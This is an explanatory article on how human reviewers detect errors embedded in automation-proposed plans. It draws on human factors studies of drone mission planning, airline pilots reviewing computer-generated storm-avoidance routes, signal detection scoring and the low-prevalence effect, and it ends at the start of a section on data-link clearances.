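# Operators' ability to detect errors in automation-proposed plans during review

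## What it means to catch an error in a proposed plan

In a growing number of jobs, a computer drafts a plan and a person, the *reviewer*, accepts, changes or rejects it. For example, flight-planning software suggests a route around bad weather, a mission planner assigns uncrewed vehicles to tasks, and a language model lists the steps it would take to finish an errand. An *embedded error* is a fault already in the plan when the reviewer sees it, such as an ignored storm, a miscalculated cost or a missing step.

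Research on how often reviewers catch errors embedded in plans comes mainly from human factors, the field that studies people at work with machines. Researchers usually plant faults in some of the plans, ask pilots, controllers or students to review all of them, and count how many faulty plans the reviewers approve. The count matters because the reviewer is often the last check before a plan takes effect.

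In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had participants review plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle to a search area. An aerial map shows the area, two vehicles and their paths. Next to each vehicle are three numbers: how long it needs to get there, how easily third parties could discover it, and how much fuel it will burn. A panel shows how much weight each number carries for the mission (45%, 45% and 10%, for example). Yellow symbols mark rain and other conditions, which change a vehicle's numbers only if they are on its path. A decision aid called the Recommender combines this information and presents the vehicle it rates higher as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The operator has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B. On a quarter of the missions, Plan A is the wrong choice because the Recommender has missed a condition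 on the path, miscalculated its effect, or both.

### Looking, noticing, judging, rejecting

If the Recommender has missed a patch of rain, the operator can catch the error only by looking at the rain symbol, noticing that the Recommender's figures leave out the rain, judging that the omission changes which vehicle is better, and rejecting Plan A. Any of these steps can fail, and an observer who sees only the wrong acceptance can't tell which one did.

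A person can look at the information that reveals an error and still not notice the error. Software can log which pages the person opened, but not what they took in. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force review of research on airliners, cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it. Olson attributes this to the page's cluttered layout, which was full of numbers that looked alike. Expectations also affect what pilots notice. According to Olson, pilots of highly automated aircraft have moved from scanning the instruments generally to checking particular indications to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. This works badly for faults they don't expect. In some flight management computers (the onboard computers that store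 and fly the route), changing the landing runway deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent, and pilots often fail to detect the deletion because it does not occur to them to check.

Judging whether a fault matters is a separate skill from noticing it, and Tatasciore and colleagues tested it in their task. On a tenth of the missions where Plan A was the right choice, the Recommender still made one or more of its usual mistakes, but they were too small, or in the wrong direction, to change the answer. Without these missions, participants could have done well by choosing Plan B whenever they saw any discrepancy. Real plans presumably contain many harmless inaccuracies, so a reviewer who rejects a plan for any inaccuracy will reject many good plans.

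Rejecting a bad plan also doesn't guarantee a good one. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, lists the possible outcomes when an operator accepts or overrides automation. In one, the operator rightly overrides an inaccurate system but then makes the wrong adjustment. This can't happen in the two-vehicle task, because Plan B is always right when Plan A is wrong, but outside the laboratory operators often have no alternative plan ready.

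The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, which Olson describes, is an extreme example of the gap between detecting an error and correcting it. The copilot had accidentally engaged the go-around mode, so the autopilot was trimming the aircraft to climb while the pilots tried to land. They recognised that something was wrong but could not work out what, and their corrections had no useful effect. The aircraft stalled and 264 people died. The pilots were responding to an action already under way rather than reviewing a plan, but a reviewer can also recognise that a plan is faulty without being able to fix it. Where no ready alternative exists, the share of faulty plans that people reject is best read as an upper limit on the share they correct.

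### Management by consent and management by exception

Under *management by consent*, the machine may act only after a person approves its proposal, while under *management by exception* it acts unless a person stops it. These are adjacent levels on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of supervisory control, which Dekker and Woods (1999) reproduce in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. On that scale, management by exception gives the supervisor a limited time to veto the machine's suggestion before it runs automatically.

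In practice, management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If the reviewer is distracted, management by consent holds up the plan, which is annoying but usually visible, while management by exception lets it through. The Airbus A320 uses management by consent in one respect, because it does not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it.

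Management by exception began as advice to human managers. Dekker and Woods trace it back more than a century and quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 recommendation that an assistant read the reports first and point out departures from past averages. Engineers adopted the idea in the 1970s, with a computer as the assistant. To see how it might work in air traffic control, Dekker and Woods gave working controllers, pilots and dispatchers invented incidents in a future system where aircraft would largely manage their own separation. Early intervention was hard to justify and added to the controllers' workload, but if they waited for better evidence, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be deteriorating. Having a computer flag the exceptions did not remove the problem, because somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the flag typically comes too early or too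 late.

Management by consent avoids this problem because the reviewer decides at a fixed point, before the automation acts. But it protects against faulty plans only to the extent that the reviewer examines them, and approving them by habit adds delay but little safety.

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality shifted their preference towards management by exception. These are stated preferences and may not match what pilots do in the cockpit. Olson names high workload and time pressure among the conditions under which most breakdowns between pilots and automation occur, so pilots seem most willing to give up the approval step at about the times when they are most likely to need it.

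### Complacency, automation bias and anchoring

When a reviewer accepts a faulty plan, researchers usually give one of three explanations. Writers outside the field often use the terms for them interchangeably.

*Complacency* is giving too little attention to checking a system that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that it occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The operator of the two vehicles would be complacent if a busy radio channel kept them from checking the map.

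*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of doing one's own full search and evaluation. The operator reads "Plan A" and treats the recommendation as final, possibly with the rain symbol in plain view. This can happen even when nothing else is competing for the operator's attention. Automation bias can produce errors of commission, where a person follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the automation gave no alert.

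*Anchoring* is the pull of a first proposal on the alternatives a person considers and on the final choice. Even a reviewer who works hard and trusts the machine very little can be anchored, because they start from the machine's plan when looking for a better one and stay near it. A colleague's first suggestion can anchor a reviewer in the same way. Anchoring can have little effect in the two-vehicle task, where the only alternative is already on the screen. It can have much more effect when reviewers have to think up alternatives themselves, as airline pilots did in an experiment on routes around storms.

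The distinctions matter mostly because the remedies differ. If complacency is the problem, taking other tasks away from the reviewer should help. If it is anchoring, a lighter workload might do very little, and it would make more sense to have reviewers sketch their own plan before seeing the machine's. The boundaries are not sharp, though. Parasuraman and Manzey note that researchers had typically studied complacency and automation bias separately, and they propose a single attention-based model for both. A count of wrongly accepted plans cannot show whether complacency, automation bias or anchoring was the cause.

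### Scoring a reviewer

A plan is sound or faulty, and the reviewer accepts it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound plan** | Correct acceptance | Disuse |
| **Faulty plan** | Misuse | Correct rejection |

The *correct acceptance rate* is the share of sound plans that the reviewer accepts, and the *correct rejection rate* is the share of faulty plans that the reviewer rejects. The correct rejection rate measures error catching directly, but it means little alone, because a reviewer who rejects every plan gets a perfect rate without distinguishing faulty plans from sound ones.

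Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty, deals with this by separating how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart from how inclined they are to say yes. Chen and colleagues apply it to automation by treating an accurate suggestion as the signal. Correct acceptance is then a "hit" and misuse is a "false alarm". (This is confusing for anyone who thinks of smoke detectors. Here a false alarm means that the reviewer did *not* object to a faulty plan.)

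The model assumes that each plan leaves the reviewer with some overall impression of soundness. Sound plans make a better impression on average than faulty ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, and the model treats both as normal distributions with the same spread. The reviewer accepts any plan whose impression is above some cut-off. Let H be the correct acceptance rate and F the share of faulty plans that the reviewer accepts. Then

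d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.4) is about −0.25. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. At zero the reviewer cannot tell sound plans from faulty ones at all. *Response bias*, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a negative value means that the reviewer leans towards agreeing with the machine.

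Suppose a hypothetical reviewer sees 200 plans, 50 of them faulty, the same mix as in the two-vehicle experiment. The reviewer accepts 135 of the 150 sound plans and rejects 30 of the 50 faulty ones, so H is 135/150, or 0.90, and F is 20/50, or 0.40. Then d′ = 1.28 + 0.25, or about 1.53, and c = −½(1.28 − 0.25), or about −0.51. The reviewer has a limited ability to spot faulty plans and clearly leans towards accepting plans.

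The reviewer is right 165 times out of 200, an accuracy of 82.5%, but a person who accepts every plan without reading it scores 75%. Accuracy can also rank reviewers misleadingly, giving a lower score to one who catches more errors. Someone with the same d′ and no bias toward accepting or rejecting (c = 0) would reject about 78% of the faulty plans, compared with 60% for this reviewer, but would also reject about 22% of the sound ones, reducing overall accuracy to about 78%.

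In some experiments, people agreed with the machine more when they were given a fuller explanation of its reasoning, so a rise in their accuracy alone would not show whether they had become better at catching its mistakes. Experimenters therefore report both accuracy and how often people catch the machine's mistakes.

### When faults are rare

In the next example, the reviewer's rates are the same, but the machine is much better and only 4 of the 200 plans are faulty. The counts below are expected values, so some are fractions.

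| | 50 of 200 faulty | 4 of 200 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans accepted | 135 | 176.4 |
| Sound plans rejected | 15 | 19.6 |
| Faulty plans accepted | 20 | 1.6 |
| Faulty plans rejected | 30 | 2.4 |
| Share of rejections that hit a faulty plan | 67% | 11% |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 82.5% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 75% | 98% |

Two out of three rejections are justified when faults are frequent, but only about one in nine when faults are rare, which means the reviewer rejects roughly eight sound plans for every faulty one caught. The reviewer's skill is the same in both columns. Reviewers who find that nearly all their objections were mistaken will probably object less often, and colleagues who have to deal with the delays may also encourage them to stop.

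Signal detection theory gives a figure for how far reviewers might move their cut-off. For a reviewer who only wants to be right as often as possible, the best cut-off is c = ln(faulty/sound)/d′, where faulty and sound are the numbers of each kind of plan. With 50 faulty plans and 150 sound ones, this is about −0.72, not far from the invented reviewer's −0.51. With 4 and 196, it is about −2.54, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1.53 would then accept about 96% of the faulty plans. A person can therefore accept almost every faulty plan by maximising accuracy, without being lazy or biased in the ordinary sense. But accuracy is the wrong goal when a faulty plan can destroy a vehicle and a needless rejection wastes a minute. For −0.51 to remain the best cut-off with 4 faulty plans in 200, accepting a faulty plan would have to be about 22 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. The stakes in safety-critical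 work are often that unequal, but a reviewer who hardly ever sees the harm may not act on them.

The best evidence that people miss more when there is less to find comes from visual search, where observers look for a target among distractors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the original result, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also cites the effect in trained radiologists and transportation security officers. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

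Finding a weapon in an X-ray image is a different task from finding a wrong assumption in a route, so the size of the effect may well differ for plans, but there is some evidence that it runs in the same direction. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier vehicle-management experiment in which Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the advice would be. Participants rejected a smaller share of the wrong recommendations when the advice was more reliable.

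Planting known faults in plans might keep reviewers alert, but the evidence from visual search is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of trials with many targets and feedback improved detection, and it also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reduced misses by scattering known targets among the ordinary trials and telling people afterwards how they had done. But the benefit depended on how often the matching target had appeared among the probes. Eye tracking showed that the probes drew people's gaze towards the features of those targets and did not lead people to inspect more items. If plan review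 works similarly, planting plans that ignore storms would teach reviewers to look for ignored storms but would do little to help them notice a missing step.

Experiments in which a quarter or more of the plans are faulty use that high rate for practical reasons. Tatasciore and colleagues chose advice that was right 75% of the time because people tend to rely on automation once it is more than about 70% reliable, and because they needed enough wrong recommendations to analyse. At a fault rate of 2%, each participant's 200 missions would have included only four wrong recommendations, and a correct rejection rate based on four plans can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Matching the 50 faulty plans that each participant saw at the 25% rate would take 2,500 missions per person, or up to about 17 hours of decisions at 25 seconds each.

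The participants were in an unusual position. Their training described the Recommender as "only reasonably reliable", they met a wrong recommendation about every fourth mission, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. They were also undergraduates with no other task. Someone who approves the plans of a dependable system may go weeks without meeting a serious fault, and may never find out about the ones they miss. A laboratory catch rate of 60% therefore doesn't predict how many faults that person would catch. The true rate is probably lower, because people who expect few faults need stronger evidence before they reject a plan, though experienced reviewers with more time and more at stake could partly make up for this. Comparisons between two displays at the same fault rate should carry over better than the catch rates themselves. But which display is better can still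 change when faults are rarer. A display that makes people readier to approve plans prevents many needless rejections when nearly all plans are sound, but the few faults it lets through may be the serious ones.

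## Airline pilots and a computer's route around storms

A pilot who doubts a computer's route around a storm has to find a better one among a very large number of possible routes, so anchoring has more room to influence the choice than it had in the two-vehicle task. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment with 30 airline pilots and a planning tool that usually suggested good routes but had a known weakness. The pilots thought aloud, so the experiment shows both how many accepted a poor route and how some of them came to accept it.

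### Three versions of a planning tool

The task was en-route replanning, or changing the route of an aircraft already in the air. The tool, the Flight Planning Testbed, showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. A second screen listed the legs of each route with their altitudes and predicted turbulence, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

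The experimenters randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

- In the *sketching* version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigational fix (a named point on the airway map) after another. The computer then worked out the fuel, the timing and the best altitudes.
- The *on-request* version added a route finder. The pilot set the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
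- The *automatic* version had both of these tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began, based on limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenters told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

The pilots were all men from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 commercial flight hours. They all worked through the same four cases in the same order during a three-hour session, about half of which was training. Unlike a crew that must consent to a new clearance in flight, they didn't have to fly an aircraft while they planned, so competing tasks can't explain what they missed.

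### The case with the planted weakness

In Case 3, the pilots were two minutes into a summer flight from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas. Thunderstorms were scattered over a large area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet.

The planner failed to account for uncertainty in the forecast. When limited to no turbulence and no precipitation, it produced an eastern route that met both limits on the forecast map. But the route ran between two large, severe storm cells and extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are known to be volatile, and the two cells could have grown and merged across the aircraft's path. When a pilot relaxed the limits to light turbulence and light precipitation, the planner produced a western route, which Layton and colleagues considered more reasonable.

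This is an example of *brittleness*, a planner's poor performance in situations that its designers did not foresee or model. The experimenters chose the case, using real weather data, to see whether pilots would apply their own knowledge of how unreliable such a forecast is.

Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Three of ten chose it in the on-request group, where the pilot's own settings determined which route the planner offered, and one of ten did in the sketching group. The correct rejection rate in the automatic group was therefore 60%, but each pilot reviewed only one faulty plan. The sketching group has no correct rejection rate because its pilots drew their own routes and had no proposal to reject.

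In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route. The ratio is right (four of ten pilots against one of ten), but the sample is far too small to support the word "caused". If the version of the tool made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 30% of experiments like this (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts). Combining the two groups that could get a route from the computer gives seven of 20 against one of ten, and chance would produce a gap like that about 21% of the time. Layton and colleagues report significance tests for several other comparisons but none for this one. Even the 40% figure is very uncertain, since four out of ten is compatible with a true rate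 between about 12% and 74%.

Every pilot saw the cases in the same order, reaching Case 3 after two cases in which the planner's routes had been good. Some of them may have learned to trust the planner, and might have been more careful if they had seen Case 3's poor suggestion first.

So the final choices in Case 3 don't establish that the automatic suggestion led pilots to choose the poor route. That argument depends on Case 1, where the groups differed much more, and on what the pilots did and said before they decided.

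### Drawing a route leg by leg

In Case 1, the pilots were flying from Portland, Oregon, to Northbrook, near Chicago, with a solid line of thunderstorms ahead. All 30 went north of the storm. Nine of ten pilots in the automatic group and nine of ten in the on-request group took the route the computer proposed. The sketching group never saw that proposal, and only two of its ten pilots drew the same route. Six chose a more cautious one farther from the storm. A difference this large would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p < 0.004).

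Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one decision. Halfway along the northern detour, at a fix in South Dakota, a pilot could turn south-east towards the destination or carry on east for another leg before turning. The computer's route turned early, which saved fuel. What happened in the sketching group went roughly like this:

1. The tool made the pilot choose the route one leg at a time, so he had to decide where to go after the South Dakota fix.
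2. To choose, he zoomed in on that part of the map.
3. The enlarged map showed that the early turn passed close to the edge of the forecast storm.
4. With that in front of him, he wondered what would happen if the storm moved farther north than predicted.
5. He chose the longer leg to leave a margin.

The pilots' remarks support the fourth step. One pilot discussed what to do if the system moved north and new thunderstorms started to "pop up".

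All but two of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer instead saw a finished line on a map of the whole country, on which the early turn was one small bend among several. Only half of the automatic group displayed the jet routes (the published airways between fixes), while all ten pilots in the sketching group did. Without the jet routes displayed, a pilot can't see what other legs are available. One pilot in the on-request group checked that the suggested route met his limits, saw that it was shorter than the original and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. His checks were correct, but none of them covered the possibility that the forecast was wrong.

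Layton and colleagues regard both the computer's route and the more cautious ones in Case 1 as reasonable, and two of the pilots who sketched their own routes wasted some fuel by leaving the original route later than they should have. The case shows that people examined a route less closely when a computer had drawn it, but not that they ended up with a worse one.

It also suggests that when the computer proposed a route mattered less than whether the pilot or the computer drew it. Pilots in the on-request group saw the computer's route only when they asked for it, and at least one had already decided from the radar picture that he wanted to go north. He then had the computer fill in the route, said it looked like what he had in mind, and accepted it. Although he had started with his own general plan, he did not notice the detail that made the pilots who sketched their routes cautious.

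The experimenters had missed that detail too. They expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not realise that Case 1 would show this effect, because they had not considered how the storm's uncertainty would affect someone drawing the route by hand. They note that they had behaved like the pilots in the automatic group.

### How the poor route survived a comparison

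In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group drew or requested routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group (p < 0.022). The automatic group also accepted the poor eastern route most often, so a failure to look for other routes does not seem to explain why four pilots accepted it.

One pilot, labelled A9, compared the computer's eastern route with the original on time, fuel and turbulence before looking at any weather. He then checked both routes against the weather and sketched a western alternative through Roswell, New Mexico. He found that the forecast for the western route had moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet along the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the computer's route.

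Several other pilots in the automatic group did the same. They noted the computer's suggested eastern route, produced a western one, and discarded it after finding moderate turbulence on it. They saw no third option, so they returned to the suggestion. Layton and colleagues identify two errors. The pilots eliminated an alternative on a single criterion when they should have weighed both routes as wholes, and they then accepted the suggestion by default. They never tested the eastern route as strictly by asking how far the forecast storms on either side of it might move.

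The test the pilots did apply favoured the computer's route. The planner had selected that route because it had no predicted turbulence, so almost any other route would look worse on a display of predicted turbulence. The eastern route was dangerous because the prediction might be wrong, and the display could not show that. A reviewer who checks a plan against the same data and by the same criterion that the planner used will mostly confirm the plan, however careful the check.

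Pilots could also fix a route with moderate turbulence. C8, a pilot in the on-request group, first got the eastern route from the planner and then sketched a western one. He too found moderate turbulence late in the flight, and he raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. A9 treated a similar flaw as a reason to drop the whole route. C8 then compared two western routes and chose one, knowing he might have to change it as the weather developed.

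These cases show two ways a first proposal can anchor a reviewer. In Case 1, the proposal limited the search. None of the 20 pilots with access to computer-generated routes drew a route on the other side of the storm, and only two drew more than one route in detail. In Case 3, the pilots searched widely but treated the proposal as the plan to fall back on. They would replace it only with an alternative that had no obvious faults, but they did not hold the proposal to that standard. A log of how many options a reviewer opened would show only the first kind of anchoring.

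### A pilot who made the same mistake alone

S6, the only sketching pilot who chose the eastern route, had no computer suggestion and built his route through a series of small decisions. From Pueblo, Colorado, he could go to Tucumcari or Amarillo, and he picked Amarillo because it was farther from a storm. From Amarillo, he compared the next few fixes and picked Wichita Falls. Each choice looked sensible on its own, but together they took him between the two severe cells. He never compared complete eastern and western routes.

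The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of strategy *elimination by aspects*. A person takes one criterion at a time and drops the options that fail it. This saves effort but can eliminate the best option because of a single weakness. A9 used the strategy on whole routes and S6 used it on single legs.

S6 also planned the first part of the flight from the wrong weather map. He used the one-hour forecast, which showed storm cells just south of Pueblo, but he would pass that area soon, and the current weather map showed no cells there. Several pilots made this mistake and seemed not to know which of the two maps was on the screen.

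When the experimenters talked to the pilots afterwards, both A9 and S6 said they preferred the western route to the one they had chosen. They evidently knew enough to judge the two routes, but the way they worked through the problem did not lead them to use that knowledge. Being asked about a decision can prompt second thoughts, which weakens this evidence. Still, it suggests that some reviewers fail because of how they compare plans, and that more training about weather would not have helped them much.

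### Whether "overreliance" explains anything

Layton and colleagues call labels such as overreliance "rather shallow", though people often use them to describe pilots who accept a computer's poor suggestion. They object partly because overreliance suggests blind acceptance, whereas most of the automatic group in Case 3 generated and evaluated alternatives. The label also gives designers little guidance. Pilots using the same automatic version explored less in Case 1 and more in Case 3, so a general tendency to trust the computer can't explain the pattern without an account of what each situation led them to do.

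The label still describes the outcome, since the pilots gave the suggestion more weight than it deserved, and the paper discusses the finding under the heading "Overreliance". Treating the computer's route as the default is arguably also a form of excessive trust, though a subtler one than failing to check the route.

If pilots accept poor routes because they trust the planner too much, warning them that it can make mistakes should lead them to reject more of those routes. If they accept them because of how the tool directs their attention, a warning may do little, but a display that forces them to look at the gap between the storms should help even those who trust the planner. The experiment tested neither the warning nor the display.

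After seeing the results, Layton and colleagues built their explanation from recordings of pilots thinking aloud. It fits the details well, particularly in Case 1, but thinking aloud is an incomplete record of what pilots think. A pilot who never mentions a forecast's uncertainty may have considered it silently and decided that it didn't matter.

### Where the suggestions helped

Case 2 is the best argument for letting the computer propose a route. On a flight from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois, the pilots could pass north or south of a line of storms. The northern route had tailwinds and the southern route had headwinds, but the southern storm cell looked smaller, which made that side tempting. Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group went south. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the on-request group went north (p < 0.044). The southern routes were safe but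 took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

Eight of the sketching pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storm, twice as many as in the automatic group, but three never opened the wind display and so did not realise they would be flying into a headwind. In the on-request group, seven of ten pilots didn't look at the winds either, but this did them no harm because the planner's route already went the right way. People who use a reliable planner can fall into the habit of incomplete checking, partly because it does no harm when the proposal is good.

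Unaided planning could also take a lot of work and use extra fuel. In Case 3, two sketching pilots each made six attempts before choosing a route, and another planned a route all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. His plan avoided the dangerous gap but could have created a different safety problem on a flight with less reserve fuel.

Case 4 had no clearly right answer. A single storm near Dallas was in the path of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Going north was about three minutes quicker and used about 2% less fuel, but the storm was drifting north-east, and pilots ordinarily prefer to pass upwind of a storm, which here meant going south. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, as the computer suggested, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten of the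 30 pilots went south, accepting the extra time and fuel use in exchange for a wider margin.

A pilot who rejects the northern route in Case 4 has made no error, but the scoring scheme would count his decision as disuse because the plan is sound. Sorting plans into sound and faulty works when the planner has ignored a storm or miscalculated a cost, but it works less well when the planner and the reviewer weigh fuel and safety margins differently.

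The counts below for all four cases are out of ten pilots per version. "Explored both sides" means the pilot produced actual routes of more than one general kind, such as one north and one south of the storm.

| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flew the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored both sides | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: took the slower southern side | 4 | 1 at most | 0 |
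| Case 2: explored both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: flew the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored both sides | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: flew north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: explored both sides | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In both Case 2 and Case 3, the group that explored the most also made the most poor choices. A difficult situation or an unattractive first option can lead people both to explore more and to choose poorly, so this pattern is no reason to discourage exploration. It does mean that the number of alternatives a person considered is a poor measure of how well they reviewed the plan.

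### The repeat with dispatchers and the 1997 paper

Airline dispatchers prepare flight plans and track flights from the ground, so a planning tool like this one would be at least as useful to them as to pilots. In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993), Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers and changed nothing else. They asked when computer-generated routes improve or worsen a dispatcher's planning, and how the routes change the dispatcher's thinking.

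Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, combined the pilots and dispatchers, 57 professionals in total. They conclude that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation can change how the person understands the situation and judges the alternatives. When the planner's brittleness produces a poor recommendation, this influence can push the person strongly towards a poor decision. Including dispatchers nearly doubles the number of people tested and makes it less likely that the influence is peculiar to pilots. But both groups worked through the same few weather cases on the same tool, so a feature of those storms could have affected both.

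The 1997 paper also lists the ways a planner can become brittle. Its designers may be unable to anticipate every scenario. They may knowingly use an oversimplified model to save money or time, or because the technology allows nothing better. They may wrongly predict how their own system will behave in some situation, or make a mistake in building it. The planner in Case 3 had an oversimplified model, since it could not reason about uncertain forecasts.

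In all of these situations, the usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Designers rely on this reviewer most for the faults they did not foresee, and they can't provide specific warnings or training for those faults. The reviewer has to check the plan against independent knowledge, and the experiment suggests that seeing the plan on the screen can make this less likely.

### Having the person plan first

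If an early suggestion impairs the reviewer's judgment, one remedy is to delay it until the reviewer has worked on the problem alone. The experiment with airline pilots gives this only slight support. Three of ten pilots in the on-request group chose the poor route, against four of ten in the automatic group, which is practically no difference. The on-request pilots could also ask for a route straight away, so the comparison is a weak test of planning before seeing a suggestion.

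Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested the remedy more directly in *Weasel*. According to their summary of the 1997 paper, when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution, poor suggestions appeared to influence them less. They wanted to know whether this held for a different task. Weasel is a program that lists the ways an enemy force might arrange its units on a battlefield, given assumptions about the terrain and the enemy's habits. Eighteen members of the US Army and Air Force worked through three scenarios. In one, Weasel's list omitted every arrangement in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

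Each participant used three procedures, one per scenario. In two of them, participants wrote a list by hand before seeing Weasel's, and could then either choose between the two lists or revise their own. In the third, they saw Weasel's list first. Two evaluators with Army experience scored the results.

Planning first did not visibly protect participants from the computer's error. Five participants repeated Weasel's omission, and four of them had written their own list beforehand. (One sentence in the paper says three repeated it, but the breakdown covers five.) Only one participant made the omission when working entirely by hand. If these counts are right, at least three people wrote a list without the flaw and then adopted it from the computer. Three of the five were experts, with six or more years of military experience.

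The "four out of five" figure is not evidence that planning first makes matters worse. Two of the three procedures had people plan first, so if the experimenters spread the procedures evenly, 12 participants planned first on the flawed scenario and six did not. The comparison would then be four of 12 against one of six, which is too few people to show a benefit or a harm.

The type of fault may also matter. In Case 3, the fault was a single risky route, and the evidence against it was visible to anyone who looked at the right part of the map. Weasel's list was missing an item, and nothing on the screen showed this. Hayes and colleagues suggest that a single risky plan may be the more dangerous kind of brittleness, partly because average solution quality did not fall when Weasel's list was flawed. But in choosing a remedy, it may be more useful to consider whether planning leads the person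 to look at the information that exposes the fault. The sketching pilots in Case 1 became cautious because choosing a leg made them look at the edge of the storm. Writing a list of enemy positions first may not lead a person to such information, and someone who then sees a tidy computer-generated list can easily conclude that the computer was more systematic.

Planning first also takes time, and the sketching pilots' six attempts at a route suggest how much. Some current tools come close to planning first without requiring a complete plan. Flyways, software described in the magazine Aerospace America, alerts airline dispatchers to possible improvements while they are planning a route. During a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. This shows that people with a workable plan of their own don't accept everything a route planner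 offers, but it doesn't measure how well they catch errors, because the figure combines good suggestions with bad ones, and a dispatcher may decline a good one that saves only a few minutes.

### Showing alternatives and other remedies

Layton and colleagues propose that the computer show the best route of each general kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it, and leave the choice to the pilot. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to choose, and might consider which route would be worse affected if the forecast were wrong. They present this as speculation and warn that people may fixate on the routes they are shown, and so miss a better one or fail to notice that one of them is poor.

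Case 3 gives another reason to doubt that showing two routes would be enough. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group already had more than one kind of route in front of them, and four of the ten still chose the eastern route. If the computer had displayed an eastern and a western route side by side, pilots who compared them on predicted turbulence would still have chosen the eastern one. Showing both might still help, because neither would be the default. But the display would probably also have to show how the routes differ, for example by shading the area that each storm could reach if the forecast were off by an hour.

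Another proposal is to add an alarm that warns when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or a rule that stops the planner from suggesting such a route. Either would have worked in Case 3. But these safeguards only cover dangers the designers have foreseen, and for those the designers can usually improve the planner itself. Human reviewers are needed mainly to catch the faults that designers didn't foresee.

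Layton and colleagues make some more modest recommendations, which are to make it unmistakable whether the screen shows current or forecast weather, to show turbulence and precipitation in one picture, and to have the flight crew and the dispatcher look at each other's proposed routes. Smith, McCoy and Layton also raised the possibility of having the person write the plan and the computer criticise it. The person would then still do the leg-by-leg work that exposed the uncertainty in Case 1, and the computer could point out a missed headwind like the one in Case 2. A designer could instead keep the computer's proposal and prompt the user to question it, which researchers have since tried with plans written by language models.

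## Airline pilots approving clearances sent by data link

The pilot in the storm experiment could see the evidence against the computer's poor route on the map. A pilot who approves a clearance, which is an air traffic controller's instruction about route, altitude or speed, may have no such evidence to look at, because the clearance can be sound and the fault can lie in what the aircraft's automation will do with it. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested whether pilots catch this kind of fault as well as faults in the clearance itself. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different fault. The pilots often failed to detect it, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation from acting.

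### From the controller's message to the autopilot

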